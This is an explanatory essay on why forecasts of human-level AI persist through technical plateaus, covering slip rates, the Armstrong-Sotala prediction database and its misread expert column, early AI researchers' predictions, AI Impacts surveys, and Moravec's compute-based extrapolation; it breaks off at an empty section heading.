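# Why predicted AI arrival dates survive technical plateaus

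## What does it mean for a forecast to outlive its trend?

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is a machine that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people. Researchers founded the field of AI in the 1950s and almost immediately began forecasting when such a machine would exist. Many later forecasters based their dates on measurable trends, such as growth in computer speed or in programs' test scores. A forecast outlives its trend when people keep believing it after that growth has slowed or stopped. They may still be right. They may have found a better reason since, or they may never have re-examined the old one.

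### Trend, inference and date

A forecast of this sort contains a trend, an inference and an arrival date. The trend is a measured quantity that grows over time, such as processor speed. The inference connects the trend to an arrival, and is usually the claim that human-level AI will exist once the quantity reaches a certain level. The arrival date is the year the forecaster derives from the trend and the inference.

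The Biological Anchors model, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra built in 2020, shows these parts unusually clearly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes how models of this type work. (It was written for RAND, an American policy research organisation; language models drafted most of the text and the researchers checked it.) The modeller estimates how much computation a human brain performs, projects the growth of the computation available to AI developers, and finds the year when the available computation reaches the brain estimate. Cotra's median was around 2050. Analysts who later used such models kept the inference but assumed a faster growth trend, and got central estimates around 2030.

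The inference can also fail while the trend holds. In a talk, Vinge (2005), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, supposed that computation would keep improving exponentially for another few decades and expected machines with more than human intellect to follow. He also suggested, half in jest, that they might not, because the effectiveness of software might grow only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each doubling of hardware would then add the same amount to what software can do, so exponential hardware growth would produce only steady progress in software. Someone who found this convincing should give up the predicted date even if hardware kept doubling on schedule.

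### How a date moves

Suppose a forecaster says in 2000 that human-level AI will arrive in 2020. The predicted wait, the number of years between the forecast and the predicted arrival date, is twenty years. In 2010 somebody asks again. If the answer is still 2020, the wait has shrunk to ten years. If the answer is 2030, the wait is still twenty years, and if it is 2040, the wait has grown to thirty. The slip rate is the number of years the arrival date has moved later, divided by the number of calendar years that have passed. The three answers give slip rates of 0, 1 and 2.

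Slip rates can also be negative, and many recent ones have been. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date AI researchers gave for "high-level machine intelligence" was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a similar survey in 2023, a slip rate of minus 13. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for its version of the question moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, a slip rate of roughly minus 6.

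We can't tell from the number alone whether a forecaster has behaved sensibly. We also need to know what date the trend would have given. Suppose the imaginary forecaster chose 2020 because computers in 2000 were a thousand times too slow and speed doubled every two years, so ten doublings would make up the difference. By 2010, five doublings have happened on schedule and five remain, so 2020 is still the right answer. But if the doubling time now lengthens to four years, the same arithmetic gives 2030, and if growth stops, it gives no date. In that last case all three answers have outlived the trend, even the one that moved by twenty years, because the forecaster would have postponed the date without reconsidering it.

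### Rival definitions of human-level AI

Dates also differ because forecasters mean different things by artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for what they are predicting. OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has described a common view that AI must match human performance at all tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that such definitions don't specify whether the human in the comparison is the best at each task, an average person or one picked at random. It also cites leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI attached a figure of $100 billion to the term.

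Human-level AI is judged by its results, whichever human it is compared with. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) distinguishes human-like intelligence, which works by processes comparable to ours, from human-level intelligence, which achieves comparable results by any means.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI by comparison with a well-educated adult, divides cognition into ten domains such as reasoning and memory, and adapts human psychological tests to each. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with very uneven profiles and a severe weakness in storing long-term memories. Google DeepMind's scheme instead rates how well a system performs separately from the range of tasks it can handle. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), this scheme places frontier language models at the first level, "Emerging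 AGI", and reserves what most people used to mean by AGI for a "Competent" level that no public system has reached.

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human level" defines nothing, because people differ too much in education, culture and access to tools for the phrase to have a fixed reference. This seems too strong for forecasting, since a threshold that is vague by some years still separates a forecast of 2030 from one of 2100. But the objection does show that a forecaster can save a predicted date by choosing a human who is easier to match.

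The choice of definition can move a forecast date by decades. In the 2023 survey, the median forecast was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for "full automation of labor." Sarma and colleagues define even the first term in two ways, once as machines that outperform humans at every task and once as machines that do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They also distinguish the existence of a capability from its deployment and from the transformation of society. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. In American manufacturing, for example, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity.

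A slip rate is therefore meaningful only when both forecasts are for the same milestone. The 2022 forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 2060, and the 2023 forecast for full automation of labour was 2116. Comparing the two would give a slip of 56 years in a single year, even though the researchers had moved their dates for both milestones earlier.

### Growth that levels off

Exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every period, cannot continue indefinitely where there is a limit. Forecasters commonly describe growth that meets a limit with an S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, found that the S-curve was the most widely used growth curve in the studies it covered. The alternatives included plain exponential laws such as Moore's law, the regular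 doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

The idea comes from population biology, and *Electricity in international comparison* (2025) explains it in terms of a growth rate and a capacity. A few rabbits on an island have plenty of grass and multiply exponentially. As their number rises, each rabbit has less grass, and each generation adds a smaller proportion to the population than the one before. The population grows fastest at the midpoint, when it is half the number the island can feed. After that, the absolute increase also shrinks, and the population eventually levels off. An observer can hardly tell from the early growth alone when this will happen. *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017) notes, for the spread of transport technologies, that modellers need data from beyond the midpoint to determine the curve's timescale.

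Much of the work on S-curves concerns adoption, such as the number of smartphones in use, where a modeller has at least a rough idea of the ceiling. Capability is harder to model because no population count gives the greatest possible speed of a computer or skill of a program. When growth slows, a forecaster has to guess whether the limit comes from the task or only from the current method.

That distinction matters because a field can keep growing after one of its technologies has levelled off. A new technology can take over and start its own S-curve, as *Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal* (2025) observes of lighting and music storage, and successive curves can form one long rise. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of forecasting research, reports the claim that a large S-curve breaks down into a cascade of smaller ones. Vinge similarly pictured progress in computer hardware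 as a curve lying on top of the curves of individual technologies. But a successor may not arrive. *Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal* is mainly about technologies that reach a plateau and stay there while manufacturers keep replacing worn-out units.

AI offers a recent, imperfect example of a takeover. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capabilities index. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Since then the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models without this feature. GPT-4.5, a model of the older type, scored 137.6 in February 2025, when OpenAI's reasoning model o1 had already scored 142.7. Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026. The older method was still improving,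 but more slowly, when the newer one passed it. It is hard to say how far the older method could have gone, because developers have since put their effort elsewhere.

### A plateau in what?

A plateau is a period in which a measured capability grows more slowly than before or stops growing. The apparent slowdown may reflect a real slowdown in one capability or across a whole field, or only a limitation of the measurement.

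Researchers measure AI progress mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Once the best models solve nearly all of a benchmark's tasks, their scores can barely rise, even if they are learning to do other things. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language model benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, and stagnated when the scores are indistinguishable but not yet close to the ceiling. On their index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

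That count needs some care, because the index cannot distinguish models that are stuck from a test that has little room left for improvement. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the statistical error expected for a test of that size. If the result is R, the index is exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the gap closes. In an invented test of 400 questions, if the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93%, the index is about 0.93. If they score 50% and 48%, it rises to about 0.98, even though half the questions remain unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the index can be high when scores are low. Some of the 29 may therefore be tests on which the models were stuck but still had plenty of room to improve.

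Faulty questions can also hold scores down. Akhtar and colleagues give the example of SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. OpenAI reported that many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions.

Models with equal scores can still differ in ability, and *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) measured this difference. The researchers took the tasks that the three strongest models of one half-year had all solved. They gave a language model acting as judge only correct solutions to these tasks and had it compare newer models with older ones in pairs. They used the comparisons to predict how the newer models would do on harder tasks, with about a fifth of the error they got by assuming that each new model was as good as the average older one. The method broke down when the technology changed, with judges from late 2024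 underestimating the reasoning models of early 2025.

One capability can lag while related ones advance. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. The 25% figure would suggest a plateau only if a series of models failed to improve on it.

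Showing that the whole field has plateaued would require evidence that many capabilities leveled off at about the same time, on tests where higher scores were still possible, and that no new method was sustaining progress.

### Two ways to be wrong

When a trend seems to flatten, people can make the mistake of keeping a date that no longer has support, or the opposite mistake of announcing a plateau that isn't there. Either forecast may later turn out right by luck, which doesn't make the original reasoning any better. For example, a new technology may make the old date correct, or growth may stop five years after somebody first declared it over.

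In 2026 AI capability as a whole was rising fast. Epoch AI found that the best models had gained about 8 points a year on its index before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's original chart, the time horizon doubled about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the chart in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models remained weaker at judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the results useful.

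There were also signs of acceleration. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) relays an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on certain tasks about twice as fast as in previous years, and that the use of AI in research might account for about 80% of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

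In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam disputes the inference from such charts. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. He also argues that OpenAI's internal figures grew far more slowly from June to October than well-known forecasts implied, though he does not claim that growth has stopped.

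Cases of dates that outlived their trends must therefore come from earlier plateaus or from particular capabilities that fell behind the rest. For AI as a whole, the question is what forecasters would do with their dates if the general rise ended. Sarma and colleagues consider this possible, for instance through a technical plateau or a shortage of computing power or credit. They expect that questions about the timing of AGI would then recede, which can be tested against the record of past plateaus.

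## Has human-level AI always been predicted to be twenty years away?

People often complain that human-level AI has been twenty years away since the 1950s. Taken literally, this means the predicted date moves back one year for every year that passes, a slip rate of 1. This could happen because the same forecasters keep postponing their dates, or because new forecasters keep choosing dates about twenty years off. Only in the first case would forecasters be holding on to a belief that events had undermined.

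### Ninety-five dated predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) supplied the best-known evidence for the complaint that human-level AI is always predicted to be twenty years away. It drew on 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had collected from literature published from 1950 onwards. They counted even philosophical arguments that computers can't think as predictions. Ninety-five of the entries implied a date for human-level AI.

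Few of these predictions came as a single year with a probability attached, so Armstrong reduced each one to a year. He used the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range, and the median expert's date when the source was a group of experts. He did not adjust the dates for predictions of partial AI or superintelligent AI, because the database held about as many of one kind as of the other. He had to guess what some phrases meant. "Within thirty years" could be a range, with a midpoint fifteen years away, or an end date thirty years away.

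On his figures, 34 of the 95 predictions (36%) put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, which is a real cluster. In a blog post on the same data, *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong set aside the twelve predictions that looked more than 75 years ahead and found about 40% of the rest near the twenty-year mark. An even spread over 75 years would have put about 13% in a ten-year band. Still, nearly two thirds of the 95 predictions fell outside the 16-to-25-year range, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common.

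Fifteen of the predictions had already failed by 2012, and the waits they gave were similar to those in the rest. Armstrong and Sotala thought it likely that recent forecasters were repeating their predecessors' errors, though fifteen cases are weak evidence. Before the 1990s, nobody in the database predicted a wait of more than fifty years. Armstrong attributes this to early sceptics, who tended to call AI impossible rather than give a date. The database therefore makes early opinion look more optimistic than it was.

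One popular explanation for favouring twenty years is that it is safe for the forecaster's career. The date is close enough to make the work seem relevant and far enough away that nobody can prove the forecast wrong before the forecaster retires. This remains a guess, because motives can't be inferred from how many years ahead the forecasts were set.

Another explanation, the "Maes-Garreau law", is easier to test. Kevin Kelly, then an editor of *Wired* magazine, formulated it in 2007 and named it after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. It holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Sotala estimated life expectancies for the people behind 55 of the predictions and compared them with the predicted dates. Most predictions did not fit the law, as only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of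 the forecaster's expected death. An earlier count had found 6 of 37.

### A misread spreadsheet column

Armstrong and Sotala also made a more damaging claim, that experts and non-experts predict alike and expertise adds nothing. Of the 62 expert predictions they counted, 34% put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 39% of the 33 non-expert predictions. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) repeated the claim in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* and noted that the two groups' dates had almost the same spread, with standard deviations of 26 and 27 years.

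Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the comparison rested on a mistake. The public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert, but it had one for how the forecaster had arrived at the prediction, with entries such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". In that column, 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority" and 33 were not, the same numbers as in Armstrong and Sotala's paper. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had misread the column.

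The "expert" label apparently covered experts who relied on intuition and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who gave a proper argument for a date could therefore count as a non-expert. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AI, counted as a non-expert, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Several people, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the mathematician I. J. Good, made more than one prediction and counted as both. Grace estimated that these double appearances made up a little over a tenth of the data. Grace thought the label tracked expertise to some extent, but not well enough to support the finding.

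Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the forecaster's field, separating researchers who worked on artificial general intelligence from other AI researchers.

| Forecasters | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 10 to 25 years twice as often as other AI researchers did. This is unsurprising, since people who think general intelligence is a century away have little reason to build a career on it. Among the other AI researchers, nearly as many predicted it would take more than 75 years as predicted 10 to 25.

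Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse, but he thought every group except "others" still preferred the band. I think the recount weakens the cluster more than this suggests. The new band is about half as wide again as the old one, yet it holds the same 36% of predictions. (The two counts may not have used exactly the same entries, because Grace's group had edited the database.)

### Who the forecasters were

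While studying past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, Luke Muehlhauser (2016) asked how these people had come to be in the database. He read several histories of the field and tracked down many of the original statements. In an edited version of the database with 65 forecasts by individuals, he found that 46, about 70%, came from three groups.

Five of the predictions came from the earliest AI scientists, all before 1971. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who had met in the 1990s, largely through mailing lists about transhumanism and the coming of superhuman machines. The remaining 23 came from interviews by Alexander Kruel. His interviewees were varied, including the mathematician Timothy Gowers and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, but they answered roughly the same questions in 2011 and 2012.

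The collectors searched for forecasts in places they already knew. MIRI, which paid for the search, had created the website that published most of Kruel's interviews, and one of its founders was prominent among the 1990s futurists. Muehlhauser suspected that people from another circle, such as machine learning researchers, might have found quite different forecasts. Forecasters also select themselves. As one reader commented under Armstrong's blog post, people are more likely to talk about AI dates in public if they think the dates are near.

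The collection also contains only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. In all three, they extrapolated computer power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's. The apparently steady twenty years therefore comes from combining a few early forecasts with many much later ones, made mostly by different people. Muehlhauser found other forecasts that the collectors had missed, so three is an undercount, but the histories he read also describe a period with few forecasts.

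### What the first AI researchers predicted

Around 1960, twenty years was a common answer. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful "artificial brain" would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if it came within a century at all. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. The same year Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do".

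Writers often quote Simon's sentence as a failed forecast of human-level AI. Muehlhauser doubts this reading, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as rough manual work, face-to-face service and some kinds of open-ended problem solving. Comparative advantage depends on relative cost, so people can have it even in work that machines are able to do. The context therefore softens Simon's economic forecast more than his technical one. The passage still contains his claim about what machines would be able to do by 1980.

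The prediction of human-level AI in his 1957 talk is harder to date. He said that the range of problems machines could handle would come to match that of the human mind "in a visible future", but he gave no number of years. The talk's ten-year deadlines were for narrower feats, such as a computer becoming world chess champion. According to a later history that Muehlhauser quotes, some of his colleagues believed that whoever understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intelligence. That inference was wrong, because progress at chess could continue for decades without bringing general intelligence much closer.

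Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime", and in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A much bolder forecast attributed to him comes from a 1970 *Life* article, in which Darrach reported that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years.

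Minsky denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". There are other reasons to distrust the article. A researcher whom Darrach had interviewed at length said that many of its direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. Darrach also misspelled the name of the robot he was writing about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

Minsky's account of his real view isn't well documented either. He recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, a third founder, that an intelligent machine would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky saying so is from 1981, and the earliest similar remark by McCarthy is from 1977. This isn't enough to compute a slip rate for Minsky. If he did forecast three to eight years in 1970, he had brought his date sharply forward since 1967, and the only evidence for that change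 is a quotation he rejected.

Good is a better case because he published several dates. In 1962 he guessed that by 1978 machines would surpass the greatest human minds and set off an explosive development in science. In 1970 he predicted an "ultraintelligent machine", one far beyond any human intellect, for about 1994. In 8 years the predicted date had moved 16 years later, a slip rate of 2, and the predicted wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

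Good gave the later date as 1994 plus or minus ten years, and using the ends of that range instead of the middle gives slip rates from 0.75 to 3.25. The two milestones also differ slightly in wording, though both describe machines well above human level. Good's central date had barely moved before this, from about 1979 in his 1959 guess to 1978 in his 1962 one. He then postponed it faster than he would have if he had always predicted AI to be twenty years away.

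Other well-informed people were more cautious, but the database records little of their caution. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky offered to bet on what an existing computer could do if properly programmed. John Pierce of Bell Labs replied that these were nice bets, "but how long do we have to wait?" Neither Shannon nor Pierce named a year. Most early AI publications did not address how soon human-level machines would come, and the doubters may have had less reason to write about it.

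In their proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, McCarthy, Minsky, Shannon and others hoped to make significant advances on language, abstraction and self-improvement in a single summer. Armstrong and colleagues judged that this would have seemed to an outsider the most reliable estimate available, since the proposers knew computers better than almost anybody and had already solved problems that looked similar. But the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in computing, attacked the field's claims in 1965 and turned out to be largely right. He argued that early successes in AI tended to lead to lofty claims and then to unexpected difficulty.

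Muehlhauser thinks he might well have believed the optimists if he had studied for fewer than 15 hours, mostly with them. After more than 40 hours, he thinks he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce.

### The poll of 1972 and the silence after it

In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in machine intelligence or close to it. He asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. Of those who answered, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said in more than 50. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

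The median answer therefore lay between 20 and 50 years. If the answers in that band were evenly spread, the median was a little over 40 years, which would put human-level AI around 2014. Only about a quarter of these researchers expected human-level AI within twenty years. Armstrong and colleagues mention the poll as a single piece of evidence that experts who publish predictions differ from the rest of their field.

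By the mid-1970s even the optimists had mostly stopped predicting that human-level AI would arrive soon. Programs that worked on simplified problems failed on larger ones, and researchers realised, as one history puts it, that their schedule "had been way ahead of reality". Funding suffered too, notably in Britain after the critical Lighthill report of 1973. According to Moravec, McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. In 1977 McCarthy still expected intelligent machines, but said that success needed conceptual breakthroughs and might take "five to 500 years".

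Muehlhauser found little sign that researchers in the next AI boom, in the 1980s, again expected human-level AI soon, though he calls the evidence mixed. Early in the decade, companies began to buy expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. One that configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Yet at a panel in 1984, close to the peak of the excitement, senior AI scientists urged their colleagues not to oversell the field, and the moderator, Drew McDermott, warned of an "AI Winter".

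Most of the experts withdrew their predictions that AI would arrive soon when their programs stopped improving as they had hoped. This is strong evidence against the idea that belief in AI's arrival persists regardless of technical progress. We know less about what the experts thought in private. Some may have moved their dates to the next century, while others may have kept them and learned not to mention them. A poll could have shown which they did, but Muehlhauser knew of no further expert survey on the question until 2005.

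### What researchers say when somebody asks them

Surveys avoid one fault of the old database by also reaching researchers who would never have volunteered a prediction. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts when there would be an even chance of high-level machine intelligence. The median answer was around 2040 to 2050. A short version of the study appeared in 2014, so the predicted wait was at least 26 to 36 years.

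The longest series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has run four surveys of people who publish in leading AI journals and at leading AI conferences. It defines "high-level machine intelligence" as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The project published the fourth edition, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, from answers given in December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian business site Portfolio, gives the date at which each edition's forecast reached a 50% chance of such machines. The waits and slip rates below are calculated from those dates.

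| Survey year | Respondents | Date for a 50% chance | Predicted wait | Slip rate since previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 years | n/a |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 years | −0.3 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 years | −12 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 years | −5 |

(Other accounts of the 2022 survey give 2060, which changes the next slip rate to minus 13.)

The predicted wait shrank throughout this series. Between 2016 and 2022 the arrival date barely moved, so the wait shrank by little more than the number of years that had passed. The date then moved much closer. Seen alone, the latest figure of 18 years might look like the old twenty-year forecast, but researchers had earlier predicted a wait of 45 years.

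A change of definition doesn't fully explain the movement, since almost all the questions were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The samples did change, however. The 2022 survey drew on two publication venues, while *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and the 2024 edition of the survey drew on six. The 2024 edition went to 19,874 email addresses, and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at these venues.

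The exact years also depend on how analysts process the answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. The 2042 figure is the year when the combined curve reaches 50%. Fitting and combining the curves both require judgement, so a difference of a year or two between editions means little.

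Changing the wording of the question matters far more. When the 2024 survey asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task, the 50% date was 2098, 56 years later than the date for tasks. This is odd, since machines that did every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job too. Portfolio reports that the survey team couldn't fully explain the gap. It is nearly three times the 19 years that the task date has moved since 2016.

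Answers to the occupation question don't support the twenty-year cliché either. In 2016 the median answer was 100 years, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The 50% date was 2116 in the 2023 survey and 2098 in the 2024 survey, so the wait fell from 93 years to 74. Researchers give different dates depending on the question, but their recent dates have moved earlier on both questions.

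None of this makes the surveys accurate. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI experts have no track record of predicting AGI, because it hasn't arrived and so nobody can score their predictions. The experts may have moved their dates too far or not far enough.

A poll from October 2026 suggests that the expected dates have since moved even closer. The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that matches or exceeds a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22% said it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The result can't be added to the series above because the sample is very small and the definition is easier to meet than the one AI Impacts uses.

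In the same poll, 52% of respondents said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% said that it existed already or would within five years, at least 18% must have given both answers, and it is puzzling how they arrived at their dates. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that needs only "grind", meaning money and hard work, from progress that needs insight. Forecasters can extrapolate the first, but they have little basis for predicting when a new insight will come.

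## What happened to the dates when the trend behind them ended?

The trend AI forecasters have used most is the growth of computing power. Some published their whole calculation, so we can see what they did with their dates when part of that growth stopped. In the 2010s, executives gave equally firm dates for driverless cars but showed much less of their reasoning.

### Moravec's calculation

Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the brain, then extrapolated how much computing power a dollar would buy to predict the year when a cheap machine would match the brain. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) starts with the retina, which has a million output fibres. Each fibre carries signals about edges and movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection, so matching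 the retina would take 100 × 1,000,000 × 10, or a billion, instructions per second, which is 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS.

Moravec checked this figure against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked through chess positions as fast as a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS would, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. This is weak support because nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

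To measure the trend, he plotted how many MIPS $1,000 would buy from 1900 onwards. He chose $1,000 as the target price because humanlike machines would make economic sense only when they cost less than people. Computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s.

The predicted year depends heavily on which doubling time continues. According to Moravec, individual AI programs had about 500 MIPS available in 1998. Reaching 100 million MIPS takes a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings. Doubling every year gives about 2016, every 18 months gives 2024, and every two years gives 2033. Moravec himself predicted the 2020s.

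Ten years earlier, in his book *Mind Children*, Moravec had put the brain at ten trillion operations per second, a tenth of the later figure. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he then expected a $10,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. In *Mind Children* he also forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would reach it before 2010.

These dates are for hardware, and Moravec expected the intelligence to take longer. He wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that robots with such computers would start to rival human intelligence by 2050. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected a much shorter gap between the hardware and the intelligence. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil -- Moore's law extrapolations* (A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way, 2004) quotes his date of 2023 for a $1,000 computer with the capability of one human brain. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025),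 he has repeatedly predicted that an AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029.

### Why processors stopped getting faster

For decades, engineers made processors faster by making transistors smaller. The power a transistor uses to switch is roughly proportional to its capacitance, the square of its voltage and the number of times it switches per second. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4, capacitance and voltage each fall by the same factor and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as fast, so it uses about half the power. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so a chip of the same size runs faster without getting hotter.

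Around 2005 this stopped working, because engineers could no longer lower the voltage much. A transistor running at a very low voltage leaks current even when it is switched off. If the voltage stays the same in the example above, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the chip gives off twice as much heat per unit of area. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion clock ticks per second in late 2004. Twenty years later, the fastest desktop processors reached about 6 billion, and only in bursts. Designers still got more work out of each tick, but single processors no longer sped up at the old rate.

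But transistors kept shrinking, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors on each chip. Graphics chips, first designed to draw images for games, contain thousands of small arithmetic units that work at once. Chips therefore kept performing more operations per second, even though no single sequence of instructions ran much faster.

Extra processors help only with work that can be divided. If 5% of a program has to run in sequence, the program can run at most 20 times as fast, even with unlimited processors, because that 5% still takes as long as before. Someone who had based a date for AI on the speed of a single processor would have needed to argue that intelligence consists mostly of divisible work.

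### Was it fair to count parallel operations?

The plateau in single-processor speed didn't undermine Moravec's forecast, because he had always counted parallel operations. His brain estimate adds up the work of a hundred billion neurons, each worth about a thousand instructions per second. The supercomputers he cited in 1998 contained thousands of processors, and he expected multiprocessor chips within a decade. In 2004 he noted that Virginia Tech had joined 1,100 dual-processor Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than ten trillion operations per second. By this count, the $10 million supercomputer predicted in *Mind Children* had arrived early.

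Counting any kind of arithmetic as equivalent is harder to defend. Moravec's unit was the instruction of a general-purpose computer, and he distinguished it from specialized computation, rating Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only a thousand MIPS for anything else. The graphics cards that seem to confirm his date cost around $1,000 and could perform on the order of 100 trillion operations per second by the early 2020s, but those operations are low-precision multiplications and additions done in large batches.

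An ordinary processor of the same period, with sixteen cores, five billion ticks per second and perhaps four instructions per tick, performs about 320 billion instructions per second, or 0.3% of Moravec's target. This comparison is a little harsh, because one modern instruction can handle several numbers at once. But in instructions per second, the unit Moravec used, ordinary processors were on course to miss his date.

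It is still reasonable to count the graphics card, because modern AI programs consist mostly of the arithmetic it does well. But that reason came from later AI research, not from Moravec's forecast. Counting parallel processors was a fair reading of the original quantity, but switching to specialised arithmetic changed the evidence after the fact. The change may be justified, but it makes the prediction less impressive.

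### One long curve

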